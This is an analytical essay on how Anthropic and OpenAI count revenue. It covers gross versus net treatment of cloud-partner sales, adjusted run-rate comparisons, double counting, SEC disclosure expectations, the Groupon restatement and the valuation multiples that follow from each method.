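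Subtracting $8 billion leaves Anthropic with $22 billion, slightly less than OpenAI. *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (Nusca, 2026) put both companies' sales at roughly $2 billion a month, so a correction of this size could determine which company had higher sales.

Axios reported that Anthropic had no immediate comment. The company maintains that its accounting follows GAAP, that it is the principal in these sales, and that the cloud companies are distribution channels.

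Dresser also claimed that OpenAI's figures were closer to what the company "would be held to as a public company". Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* disputed this at the time, and the claim looks weaker now that Anthropic is a public company and still counts cloud sales in full. US rules don't favour net reporting in general, and the two companies have different contracts.

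Rolfes told Morningstar that neither company was reporting "on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit". He was talking about annual recurring revenue, which auditors don't normally check. He seems to have been too hard on Anthropic over cloud sales, because the company also reports them gross in its S-1's annual accounts, which an independent auditor has to sign.

OpenAI's run rate still includes the 20% it pays Microsoft. This is normal accounting, but if the aim is to exclude money that goes to partners, Microsoft's share has to come off too. Subtracting the full 20% from $24 billion leaves about $19 billion, which is less than the $22 billion Anthropic has left after Dresser's correction. OpenAI falls behind if it pays Microsoft more than about 8%.

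### What each estimate requires

The $8 billion is 27% of $30 billion. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances later gave Axios a much smaller reduction of 6% to 10%, or $1.8 billion to $3 billion on $30 billion.

Both estimates are the product of two numbers. Let *C* be the share of Anthropic's sales that customers make through cloud partners, and *p* the part of those sales that the partners keep. Then

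> Reduction from switching to net reporting = C × p

If half of all sales go through cloud partners and the partners keep 20% of those sales, the reduction is 10%. The table shows what share the partners would have to keep to produce each estimate.

| Share of sales through clouds (C) | Partners' cut (p) needed for 27% | Partners' cut (p) needed for 6–10% |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (January–June 2026) | 56% | 12.5–21% |
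| 79% (all consumption fees) | 34% | 8–13% |
| 100% | 27% | 6–10% |

The 79% is a rough ceiling on the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from cloud sales. Sacra reports that consumption fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and cloud customers usually pay by use. Many customers also pay consumption fees directly to Anthropic, so the cloud share is lower.

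Cloud partners took a 16% cut of cloud sales in 2025, which came to 7.7% of Anthropic's revenue, near the middle of Axios' range. At the same rate, subtracting the partners' cut would lower the $30 billion run rate by about $2.3 billion. Even if every consumption fee had come through a cloud partner, the reduction would have been less than half of Dresser's $8 billion.

A forecast from before the memo also supports the lower estimate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Information, which expected these fees to reach $1.9 billion in 2026 and $6.4 billion in 2027, or about a tenth of projected revenue. The analysis put the 2025 fees at about $360 million, close to the $351 million that Reuters later calculated from Anthropic's draft filing.

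However, The Information's sources also said that Amazon had been getting roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon. Under that formula, the fee per dollar of sales rises as Claude becomes cheaper to run. This fits well with the jump in Anthropic's payments to the cloud companies, from roughly one cent per dollar of cloud sales in 2024 (about $1.3 million in total) to 16 cents in 2025. A fixed percentage wouldn't have risen like that unless the contracts changed, but a share of profit could have if Anthropic made almost no profit on these sales in 2024.

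If all three cloud companies had Amazon's reported terms, their fees in the first half of 2026 would have come to about 20% of Anthropic's revenue, or $6 billion on the $30 billion run rate. This is the reading of the evidence most favourable to Dresser's claim, but it still falls short of the reduction Dresser claimed. A fee of half the gross profit can't exceed half the sale, so with 48% of sales going through the cloud companies, the reduction can't exceed 24%, or $7.2 billion.

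The 6% to 10% range is the better estimate because it agrees with the 2025 accounts and comes from someone who reportedly knows the finances. But it could be too low for 2026, so 20% is a sensible worst case for the comparisons below.

### Formulas for three common bases

The two companies' figures can be put on a common basis in several ways. Someone who wants to know how widely businesses use each company's models might compare total customer spending on them. An investor might prefer to compare the revenue left after payments to partners. Another option is to recalculate one company's figure using the other's method.

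The formulas use *C* and *p* as above, and these amounts:

- *A* is Anthropic's published run rate and *O* is OpenAI's.
- *M* is the part of *O* that comes from Microsoft's payments for Azure sales.
- *r* is the percentage of its other revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft.
- *U* is what customers spend on OpenAI's models through partners that OpenAI leaves out of *O*.

| Basis | Anthropic | OpenAI |
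|---|---|---|
| All customer spending | A | O + U |
| Revenue after payments to partners | A × (1 − C × p) | O − r × (O − M) |
| The other company's method | A × (1 − C × p) | O + U |

Each number in the bottom row should be compared with the other company's published figure. Comparing the two bottom-row numbers with each other would put Anthropic on a net basis and OpenAI on a gross basis, which is the original problem in reverse.

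In March 2026, Microsoft kept 80% of Azure sales (*U*) and paid OpenAI 20% (*M*), so *U* was four times *M*. Under the April contract, as the technology newsletter Stratechery described it at the time, *M* is zero, so OpenAI's revenue can't be used to estimate how much customers spend on Azure.

The formulas ignore the small difference in how the two companies annualize subscriptions, which is too small to affect any of the results.

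### The March and summer figures compared

In the later pair of run rates, Anthropic's was over $65 billion at the end of July, and OpenAI's, reported in August, was over $40 billion. Anthropic's later accounts are consistent with its figure, though The Next Web had reasonably cautioned, in *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says*, that the figure came from one source and one very strong month, shortly before a share sale.

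Several of the other inputs are assumptions:

| Input | March 2026 | Summer 2026 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $19 billion | $65 billion | Reported |
| O | $25 billion | $40 billion | Reported |
| C × p | 6–10% | 6–10% | Assumed, using the range from Axios' source |
| M | $0.58 billion | $0 | Assumed to be 2.3% of revenue in March, as in 2025, and nothing after the April contract |
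| r | 20% | 20% | Reported rate, assumed to apply to all revenue except M |
| U | $2.3 billion | $16 billion | Assumed to be 4 × M in March and 40% of O in summer |

The 40% comes from OpenAI's two figures for September, which were almost $50 billion on its own method and nearly $70 billion on Anthropic's. Nothing confirms that the proportion was the same in August.

These inputs give the following results, in billions of dollars:

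| Basis | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, March | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 19 | 25 | 65 | 40 |
| All customer spending (Anthropic's method for both) | 19 | 27.3 | 65 | 56 |
| OpenAI's method for both | 17.1–17.9 | 25 | 58.5–61.1 | 40 |
| Revenue after payments to partners | 17.1–17.9 | 20.1 | 58.5–61.1 | 32 |

OpenAI was larger in March on every basis. Its published lead of $6 billion grows to between $7 billion and $8 billion if both companies use OpenAI's method, and to a little over $8 billion if both use Anthropic's. If Microsoft's payments were closer to 8% of OpenAI's revenue, as the leaked records imply, customer spending on OpenAI's models would have been about $33 billion and the lead would have been even larger.

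Subtracting Microsoft's share from OpenAI's figure shrinks its lead over Anthropic to between $2 billion and $3 billion. OpenAI stays ahead because its remaining $20.1 billion exceeds Anthropic's full $19 billion before any deduction.

By summer, Anthropic led OpenAI by $25 billion in annualized revenue. Using OpenAI's method for both companies reduces that lead to between $18.5 billion and $21.1 billion, in line with Axios' estimate of roughly $19 billion to $21 billion. The worst-case reduction of 20% would leave Anthropic with about $52 billion, and Dresser's 27% would leave it with about $48 billion, both well above OpenAI's $40 billion.

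Anthropic's figure would have to be reduced by 38% to match OpenAI's. For that to happen, with 48% of sales going through cloud partners, the partners would have to keep 80% of each of those sales. Microsoft kept that share on Azure, but nothing suggests that Anthropic ever accepted such terms.

Subtracting Microsoft's share widens Anthropic's lead to between $26.5 billion and $29.1 billion, which is more than the published gap. But OpenAI may pay less than the full 20%. The leaked payments for the first half of 2025 were about 11% of revenue, though they were probably net of what Microsoft owed OpenAI. At 11%, OpenAI would keep about $36 billion of its $40 billion, and Anthropic's lead would be between $23 billion and $25.5 billion.

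This comparison treats Microsoft's share as a payment to a sales partner, which is debatable because Microsoft takes it even when it played no part in finding the customer. But OpenAI owes that share on almost every sale, so a dollar of its revenue is worth less to its shareholders than a dollar of Anthropic's direct sales is to Anthropic's, other costs being equal.

### Two months when the method could decide the ranking

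The ranking was least certain in April, the month of Dresser's memo. OpenAI's run rate was probably between the $25 billion reported for February and $26.8 billion, which is four times its second-quarter revenue. On OpenAI's method, Anthropic's $30 billion run rate becomes $27 billion to $28.2 billion, which puts Anthropic narrowly ahead. The worst-case reduction of 20% leaves Anthropic with about $24 billion, less than OpenAI.

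Dresser's ranking may therefore have been right on the basis she chose, even though her $8 billion figure was probably too high. If Microsoft's share is also subtracted, OpenAI's figure is between $20 billion and $21.4 billion, and Anthropic leads even in the worst case.

The companies also look close in September, this time on Anthropic's method, with OpenAI at nearly $70 billion and Anthropic at an estimated run rate of about $71 billion at the end of the month. Both figures are too approximate to show which company's customers were spending more. On OpenAI's usual method, Anthropic is ahead, at roughly $64 billion to $67 billion compared with almost $50 billion for OpenAI. After payments to partners, OpenAI's figure is about $40 billion, and Anthropic's is larger by around 60% or more.

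The September result depends on about $20 billion a year of partner sales that OpenAI normally leaves out. That is surprisingly large, since Azure customers spent at most about $1.5 billion on OpenAI's models in all of 2025. Sales through Amazon may explain part of the increase. Stratechery argues that many businesses care most about getting models on the cloud they already use.

OpenAI may also have included sales that Anthropic's method excludes. For example, Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own office software. Anthropic doesn't count what customers pay for such products, so if OpenAI counted those subscriptions in full, the $70 billion is too high for a fair comparison.

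Even a correct total for customer spending would be a poor guide to OpenAI's finances, because it would include Azure sales that no longer bring OpenAI any revenue. It would measure only demand for the models.

### Why "net" means different things for the two companies

The cost of running the models complicates the comparison further, because Anthropic pays it on sales through Amazon, whereas Microsoft paid it on Azure.

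Suppose running the model costs $15 for each $100 that a customer spends, and Amazon's fee is $16:

| | Claude through Amazon | OpenAI's models through Azure, before the April 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Partner keeps | $16 | $80 |
| Net revenue | $84 | $20 |
| Running costs the AI company pays | $15 | $0 |
| What the AI company has left | $69 | $20 |

The Claude sale brings in 4.2 times as much net revenue as the Azure sale, but after the cost of running the model, Anthropic keeps only about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. If that cost were $50, Anthropic would keep $34 and OpenAI would still keep $20. If it were $64, each company would keep $20.

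A fairer comparison would add the running costs to OpenAI's revenue, as if Microsoft had paid OpenAI $35 and OpenAI had spent $15 of it on computing. This would make little difference to the totals for March. The assumed Azure sales were about $2.9 billion a year, so running costs of 15% of sales would add about $0.4 billion to OpenAI's $25 billion. At 50%, they would add about $1.5 billion.

However, the different meanings of "net" might explain Dresser's $8 billion. If all of Anthropic's partners receive half the gross profit, then $15 of each $100 in cloud sales pays for computing, and the partner and Anthropic get $42.50 each. Counting only Anthropic's share as revenue would reduce its reported revenue by 57.5% of cloud sales, or 27.6% of the total. On a $30 billion run rate, that is $8.3 billion.

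This calculation treats Anthropic's sales like OpenAI's 20% from Azure, as an amount with no running costs left to pay. The match with OpenAI's estimate may be a coincidence. Coverage of the memo doesn't explain how OpenAI reached its estimate, and the $15 comes from accounts that Anthropic published six months after the memo.

If OpenAI calculated the figure this way, the correction was unfair. Anthropic buys computing to supply its customers, just as OpenAI does for ChatGPT, and neither company subtracts that cost from its direct sales revenue. Subtracting it only from Anthropic's cloud sales would make Anthropic look smaller just because it pays for the computing itself.

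The Azure problem disappeared from OpenAI's run rate when Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, but it could return with Amazon. If Amazon pays to run OpenAI's models and gives OpenAI a percentage, OpenAI will again have no running costs to pay out of that net revenue. If OpenAI pays for the computing, its net revenue will be comparable to Anthropic's.

### Counting the same sale twice

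People often add AI companies' revenues together to measure the whole industry. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds the two companies' summer run rates to get $105 billion. The total counts no sale twice, because each company includes only sales of its own models, but it mixes the two accounting methods, as the paper acknowledges in a note. Using OpenAI's method for both companies would give about $100 billion, and using Anthropic's would give about $121 billion if the assumed $16 billion of partner sales is right.

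Mixing the two companies' methods has little effect on the main finding that combined revenue grew about 3.5 times between the start of the year and August. Applying OpenAI's method to Anthropic's revenue at both dates, with the same 8% reduction, gives combined growth of about 3.4 times.

Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue to the AI developers' revenue counts some money twice. Amazon sells Claude to its customers and sells computing to Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), so some money appears in both companies' accounts.

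The table shows three $100 sales, again assuming running costs of $15. It also assumes that Amazon reports only its fee on Claude sales and that Microsoft reports the full price of sales on Azure.

| Sale | AI company reports | Cloud company reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through Amazon | $100 | $16 fee and $15 for computing | $131 |
| OpenAI's models through Azure, before the April 2026 change | $20 | $100 | $120 |
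| ChatGPT subscription, with Microsoft supplying the computing | $100 | $20 revenue share and $15 for computing | $135 |

Customers spent $300, but the companies' revenues add up to $386 because some of that spending is counted twice. Since April, an Azure sale has been counted only once, with Microsoft reporting $100 and OpenAI reporting nothing.

The total would be worse if Amazon also regarded itself as the principal on Claude and reported the full $100. The two companies' revenues from that sale would then total $215. Each company applies the control test to its own accounts, so an outsider adding their revenues together can't assume they reached matching answers.

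Sacra puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses at $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against revenue of $16.956 billion. If Anthropic's suppliers recorded all of those expenses as revenue, their sales and Anthropic's would total $26.8 billion, 58% more than Anthropic's customers paid. The suppliers include SpaceX as well as the three big cloud companies. Cape Fear Advisors found a contract in SpaceX's prospectus under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year.

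OpenAI's case is more extreme. Microsoft reported $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI for the three months to September, and OpenAI's own revenue for that period was probably about the same. Adding them gives $20 billion, but OpenAI's customers paid only about half of that. OpenAI could afford to pay Microsoft this much because investors covered its losses, so some of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI's investors rather than from AI users.

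Amazon also gains from Anthropic as an investor. Fortune reports that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from a higher valuation of its holdings. These gains don't come from sales to customers, so treating them as income from selling AI would mix investors' expectations of Anthropic's future sales with its actual sales.

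The same problem arises with companies that build products on the models. If a programmer pays $20 a month for a coding tool and its maker spends $12 of that on Claude, the maker and Anthropic together report $32 in revenue. A measure of what people spend on AI should count only the programmer's $20.

Exponential View, a technology research newsletter, has tried to remove such overlaps. You and Bye cite its estimate that the whole generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $105 billion would be 60% of that total. But the $105 billion is from August, and Anthropic's run rate alone rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by the end of July, so the two companies' share in June was probably lower.

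## What the stock market filings disclose and what rests on the numbers

Buyers of newly listed shares can sue the company if its registration statement contains a serious error, even an honest one. Anthropic therefore took a bigger legal risk by putting its $81 billion run rate in its S-1 registration statement than by announcing run rates as a private company. But the run rate is not among the numbers in the filing that auditors check.

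### Which figures auditors have checked

US rules require an independent auditor to examine the annual accounts of a company going public. Anthropic's latest audited year is 2025, when its revenue was $4.585 billion. Rijo notes that its accounts for the first nine months of 2026, which show revenue of $33.2 billion, are unaudited. Auditors have examined only about an eighth of the revenue Anthropic has reported for the period since the start of 2025.

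Anthropic's 2026 audit will come with its first annual report, which is due by the end of March 2027. Anthropic marked itself as a "non-accelerated filer" on the cover of its S-1, and companies in that category, which includes newly listed ones, have 90 days after the end of the year to file.

The quarterly figures still have to follow GAAP, and auditors usually review them. In a review, auditors question managers and look for unexpected changes, but they test individual sales much less than in an audit.

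The run rate gets even less scrutiny, and Anthropic explains it less than some of the other measures it defines itself, such as "Adjusted Operating Income". According to Ehsan, Adjusted Operating Income was $2.463 billion in the third quarter, while the GAAP result was an operating loss of $567 million. SEC rules require a company to show how it gets from the GAAP figure to an adjusted profit like this one, but no similar rule requires Anthropic to explain why its run rate was $13 billion higher than four times its quarterly revenue.

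### What the SEC expects of a run rate

Run rates fall under the SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition*, which took effect in February 2020. The guidance covers the performance measures that companies use in the part of a filing where managers explain the results. According to KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020), the SEC generally expects a company to define the measure clearly, explain the calculation, and say why the measure is useful to investors and how managers use it.

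The law firm Goodwin (2020) adds that the published measure should not differ materially from the one managers use to run the company. This is meant to stop a company from showing investors a more flattering figure than the one it uses internally.

Under the guidance, a company that changes its method should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how much difference it made. The company may also have to recalculate earlier figures if the change is significant. EY (2020) points out that the guidance does not create new rules. Companies already had to add any information needed to keep a measure from misleading investors.

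Anthropic explains the definition and calculation of its run rate well in its filing, which gives the formula, the date of the figure and several of its weaknesses. The company does not seem to have changed its method for the filing, since Willison quoted the same formula in May. Press coverage of the filing includes little about how managers use the run rate, so that part is harder to judge.

A change of method can distort growth comparisons. KSL says OpenAI gave investors two run rates for September at separate events. Comparing the higher one, nearly $70 billion, with February's $25 billion would suggest that sales had almost tripled, but by OpenAI's usual method they had doubled. A listed company that published both figures would have been expected to explain the difference, but OpenAI is private, and the explanation came from unnamed sources.

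### What SEC staff ask, and when the letters come out

While reviewing a registration statement, SEC staff send the company written questions about anything that looks unclear or doubtful. The company replies in writing and, if necessary, amends the filing. Staff can keep asking questions after the listing.

JD Supra reproduces part of one such exchange about performance measures. The staff had noticed that a broadcasting company discussed its subscriber numbers on investor calls, and asked it to discuss them in its filings too, with earlier figures for comparison, or explain why it didn't need to. The company agreed to add the comparisons. Anthropic could get a similar letter if its executives quote a run rate to investors but leave it out of its quarterly reports.

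Anthropic's letters are not yet public, so it isn't known what, if anything, the SEC staff asked about gross reporting. The SEC's waiting period of 20 business days runs until about 17 December, allowing for Thanksgiving.

Limited evidence suggests that the review did not change Anthropic's reported revenue, at least in its later stages. The draft that Reuters saw in September gave 2025 revenue as nearly $4.6 billion, according to Mills, and the public S-1 gave the same amount. Rijo explains that a first amendment usually either answers the staff's comments or updates the accounts, and that Anthropic's updated the accounts. The staff may still have objected earlier in the summer and accepted the company's answer.

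The letters may also leave out the most useful details, because companies can ask the SEC to keep commercially sensitive passages confidential. The terms of Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google are obvious candidates for such a request.

### Groupon's restatement in 2011

Groupon is the best-known example of a company that switched from gross to net revenue reporting before going public. It sold discount coupons for restaurants, spas and other local businesses. In an example from CNN (2011), Groupon sells a $10 coupon, keeps $5 and passes $5 to the business. Groupon had been reporting the whole $10 as revenue. In September 2011, while its registration was still pending, it began reporting only the $5 it kept.

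The table uses figures from CNN and the Associated Press (2011).

| Period | Revenue, gross basis | Revenue, net basis | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $713.4 million | $312.9 million | 56% |
| January–June 2011 | $1.5 billion | $688 million | 54% |
| April–June 2011 | $878 million | $392.6 million | 55% |

*Groupon's Revenue Measure Shrinks More Than 50%* explains that Groupon's losses barely changed because its expenses fell by the same amount as its revenue. In a note to its accounts quoted by Crikey, the company said it was correcting "an error in its presentation of revenue". It continued with the listing, and by 1 November it had filed *Amendment No. 7 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2011).

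Anthropic is on the opposite side of the sale from Groupon. Groupon found the customer and took the money, while a restaurant cooked the meal. When a bank buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon finds the customer and takes the money, as Groupon did, and Anthropic supplies the product, as the restaurant did. Groupon's correction therefore suggests that Amazon should report only its fee and, if anything, supports Anthropic's decision to report the full price.

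The Groupon comparison helps Anthropic less on Bedrock, because Amazon's computers produce Claude's answers there, while Groupon did not prepare the meals it sold vouchers for. Groupon also made its correction under older accounting guidance, before FASB rewrote the test for who controls a sale.

Even if Anthropic had to switch, much less revenue would disappear: about 8% for 2025, compared with more than half for Groupon.

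An earlier episode in Groupon's listing is closer to Anthropic's situation. Groupon's first filing emphasised a measure of profit that left out much of its marketing spending. Critics ridiculed the measure, and Groupon dropped it in the next draft. Anthropic records cloud partners' fees as a sales and marketing expense, so a similar measure would exclude those fees from its costs but still count the resulting sales as revenue.

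### How the choice of measure changes a valuation multiple

Investors often compare companies by dividing each one's value by its revenue. A company worth $100 billion with revenue of $10 billion has a multiple of 10. A high multiple usually means investors expect fast growth or large profits, but it can also mean the company counts its revenue cautiously.

The value depends on which shares are counted. Ehsan relays reports that bankers expected the offering to value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options. His figures imply a value of about $1.09 trillion at the final offer price of $83 if only existing shares are counted.

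| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount | Multiple at $1.09 trillion | Multiple at $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate on 31 October | $81 billion | 13.5 | 18.5 |
| The same, less 8% for cloud partners' fees | $74.5 billion | 14.6 | 20.1 |
| Third-quarter revenue × 4 | $67.8 billion | 16.1 | 22.1 |
| Revenue over the 12 months to September | $35.3 billion | 30.9 | 42.5 |

The choice of period has the largest effect in the table, because Anthropic grew so quickly, and switching from gross to net reporting has the smallest. The number of shares also matters, so a multiple is of little use unless its author explains which shares it covers.

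For OpenAI, the accounting method matters much more. Rolfes (2026), an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, gave figures in June that imply a value of $852 billion. Muppidi's *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap* reported a run rate of $25 billion, which puts the value at 34 times the run rate. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* estimates that counting Azure sales in full would raise the run rate to about $35 billion, which would lower the multiple to about 24.

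Sacra's estimate is probably too high. It implies $12.5 billion in annual Azure sales, compared with at most about $1.5 billion in 2025. Adding $2.3 billion instead of $10 billion fits Microsoft's payments to OpenAI better and gives a multiple of 31.

The difference matters more for OpenAI's current fundraising. The company is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That is 25 times its usual run rate of $50 billion, but about 18 times the $70 billion figure calculated with Anthropic's method. Anthropic's offer price valued it at 18.5 times its run rate. OpenAI therefore looks about a third more expensive than Anthropic if each company uses its own method, and about equally expensive if both use Anthropic's.

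This helps to explain why investors asked for the $70 billion figure, but using it to value OpenAI would be a mistake. Suppose an investor thinks both companies deserve the same multiple:

- With partner sales counted in full, 18.5 × $70 billion values OpenAI at about $1.3 trillion.
- With partners' shares taken out, 20.1 × $50 billion values it at about $1.0 trillion.

Both calculations treat the companies consistently, but their results differ by almost $300 billion. Partners' shares make up about 8% of Anthropic's gross revenue, compared with 29% of OpenAI's. The lower result is better, because OpenAI's shareholders get nothing from money that Microsoft or Amazon keeps.

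On 4 December, Anthropic's shares were 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. If the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, its valuation had risen from 18.5 to about 27 times the October run rate.

### Measures that depend less on the method

Comparing Anthropic's gross profit with other companies' avoids the problem only if the reader first moves the cloud partners' fees into cost of revenue.

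Operating profit is the same under gross and net reporting, and regardless of where the company records the fees. But large temporary costs can change it a lot. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, even though revenue rose 47%. The company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost far more than long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

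Net profit is even less useful. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.291 billion, but $21.936 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which were unrelated to customers or computing costs.

In October, Mills told readers to be wary of reports that Anthropic had made an operating profit in the second quarter, because the figures given to investors had left out share-based pay. The $974 million profit in the filing is a GAAP figure, which counts that pay as an expense, so Anthropic did make an operating profit that quarter.

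Cash flow doesn't depend on gross or net reporting either, because the same money reaches the bank account. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year, and that a source put the money on its balance sheet at $130 billion. At that rate, the money could last almost three years without new funding. This comparison is probably the most useful one for judging whether OpenAI can pay its bills, although it is a poor measure of how many people buy its models.

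### What investors can see today

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for 2025 | $4.585 billion, in published audited accounts | $13.07 billion, from leaked audited accounts |
| Latest quarterly revenue | $16.956 billion for July–September, published | $6.7 billion for April–June, reported by Reuters |
| Latest run rate | About $81 billion on 31 October, published | About $50 billion at the end of November, from unnamed sources |
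| Run-rate formula | Published | Reported by The Information; the company won't discuss it |
| Sales through cloud partners | Counted in full | Mostly left out, according to unnamed sources |
| Latest operating result | Loss of $567 million for July–September, published | Loss of $20.9 billion for 2025, leaked |

The lack of published accounts from OpenAI affects other companies too. Shares in AI companies fell in October when OpenAI's run rate of almost $50 billion came out, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). Investors had learned only that the earlier figure counted OpenAI's sales differently; OpenAI had not lost any customers.

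AI shares fell again on 4 December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the run rate had barely changed in two months. Nvidia lost 8% and the computing company CoreWeave lost 12%, though Forlini notes that a Senate hearing involving Nvidia's chief executive had also unsettled investors.

OpenAI has shown no sign of changing its method since September, but it declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure. The shortfall against its plans offers a rough check. Forlini reports that the $50 billion was about 20% below internal expectations, which implies a target of about $62 billion for the end of November. Steady growth from $50 billion in September to the reported goal of $70 billion in December would put OpenAI at about $63 billion by the end of November. Because these two estimates are close, the year-end goal probably uses OpenAI's usual method, and the company is well behind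 it.

Accounts still differ on how OpenAI counts sales made through partners. Mills writes that OpenAI records its share of certain partner sales, while Reuters wrote that OpenAI leaves out sales through partners such as Amazon and Google. Reuters may have meant only the part of each sale that the partner keeps. If OpenAI leaves out the whole sale, its run rate omits money it receives.

### What OpenAI's filing would have to show

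OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and EconoTimes reports that it is aiming for the first half of the year. A company of its size has to publish three years of audited income statements. If OpenAI files after mid-February, those statements must include 2026, when its contract with Microsoft changed.

The notes to the accounts should contain several details that outsiders now get from leaks. OpenAI will have to explain any important judgment about whether it is the principal or the agent in sales through partners. It must also break down its revenue by type and disclose the amount from each customer that accounts for at least 10% of the total. Because Microsoft is a large shareholder, OpenAI must describe significant transactions between them, which should show how much revenue share it pays and where it records the cost.

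Companies must also attach their most important contracts, although they may redact sensitive terms. Even a redacted Amazon contract could show who sets the price on Bedrock and who is responsible to the customer, the two facts most relevant to whether OpenAI should report those sales in full.

OpenAI won't have to publish a run rate. If it publishes one, the 2020 guidance will apply and the company will have to define the figure, which it now refuses to discuss.

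Investors may not have long to study the filings. A company that files confidentially must publish its registration statement and earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Anthropic's shares began trading 24 days after its S-1 became public.
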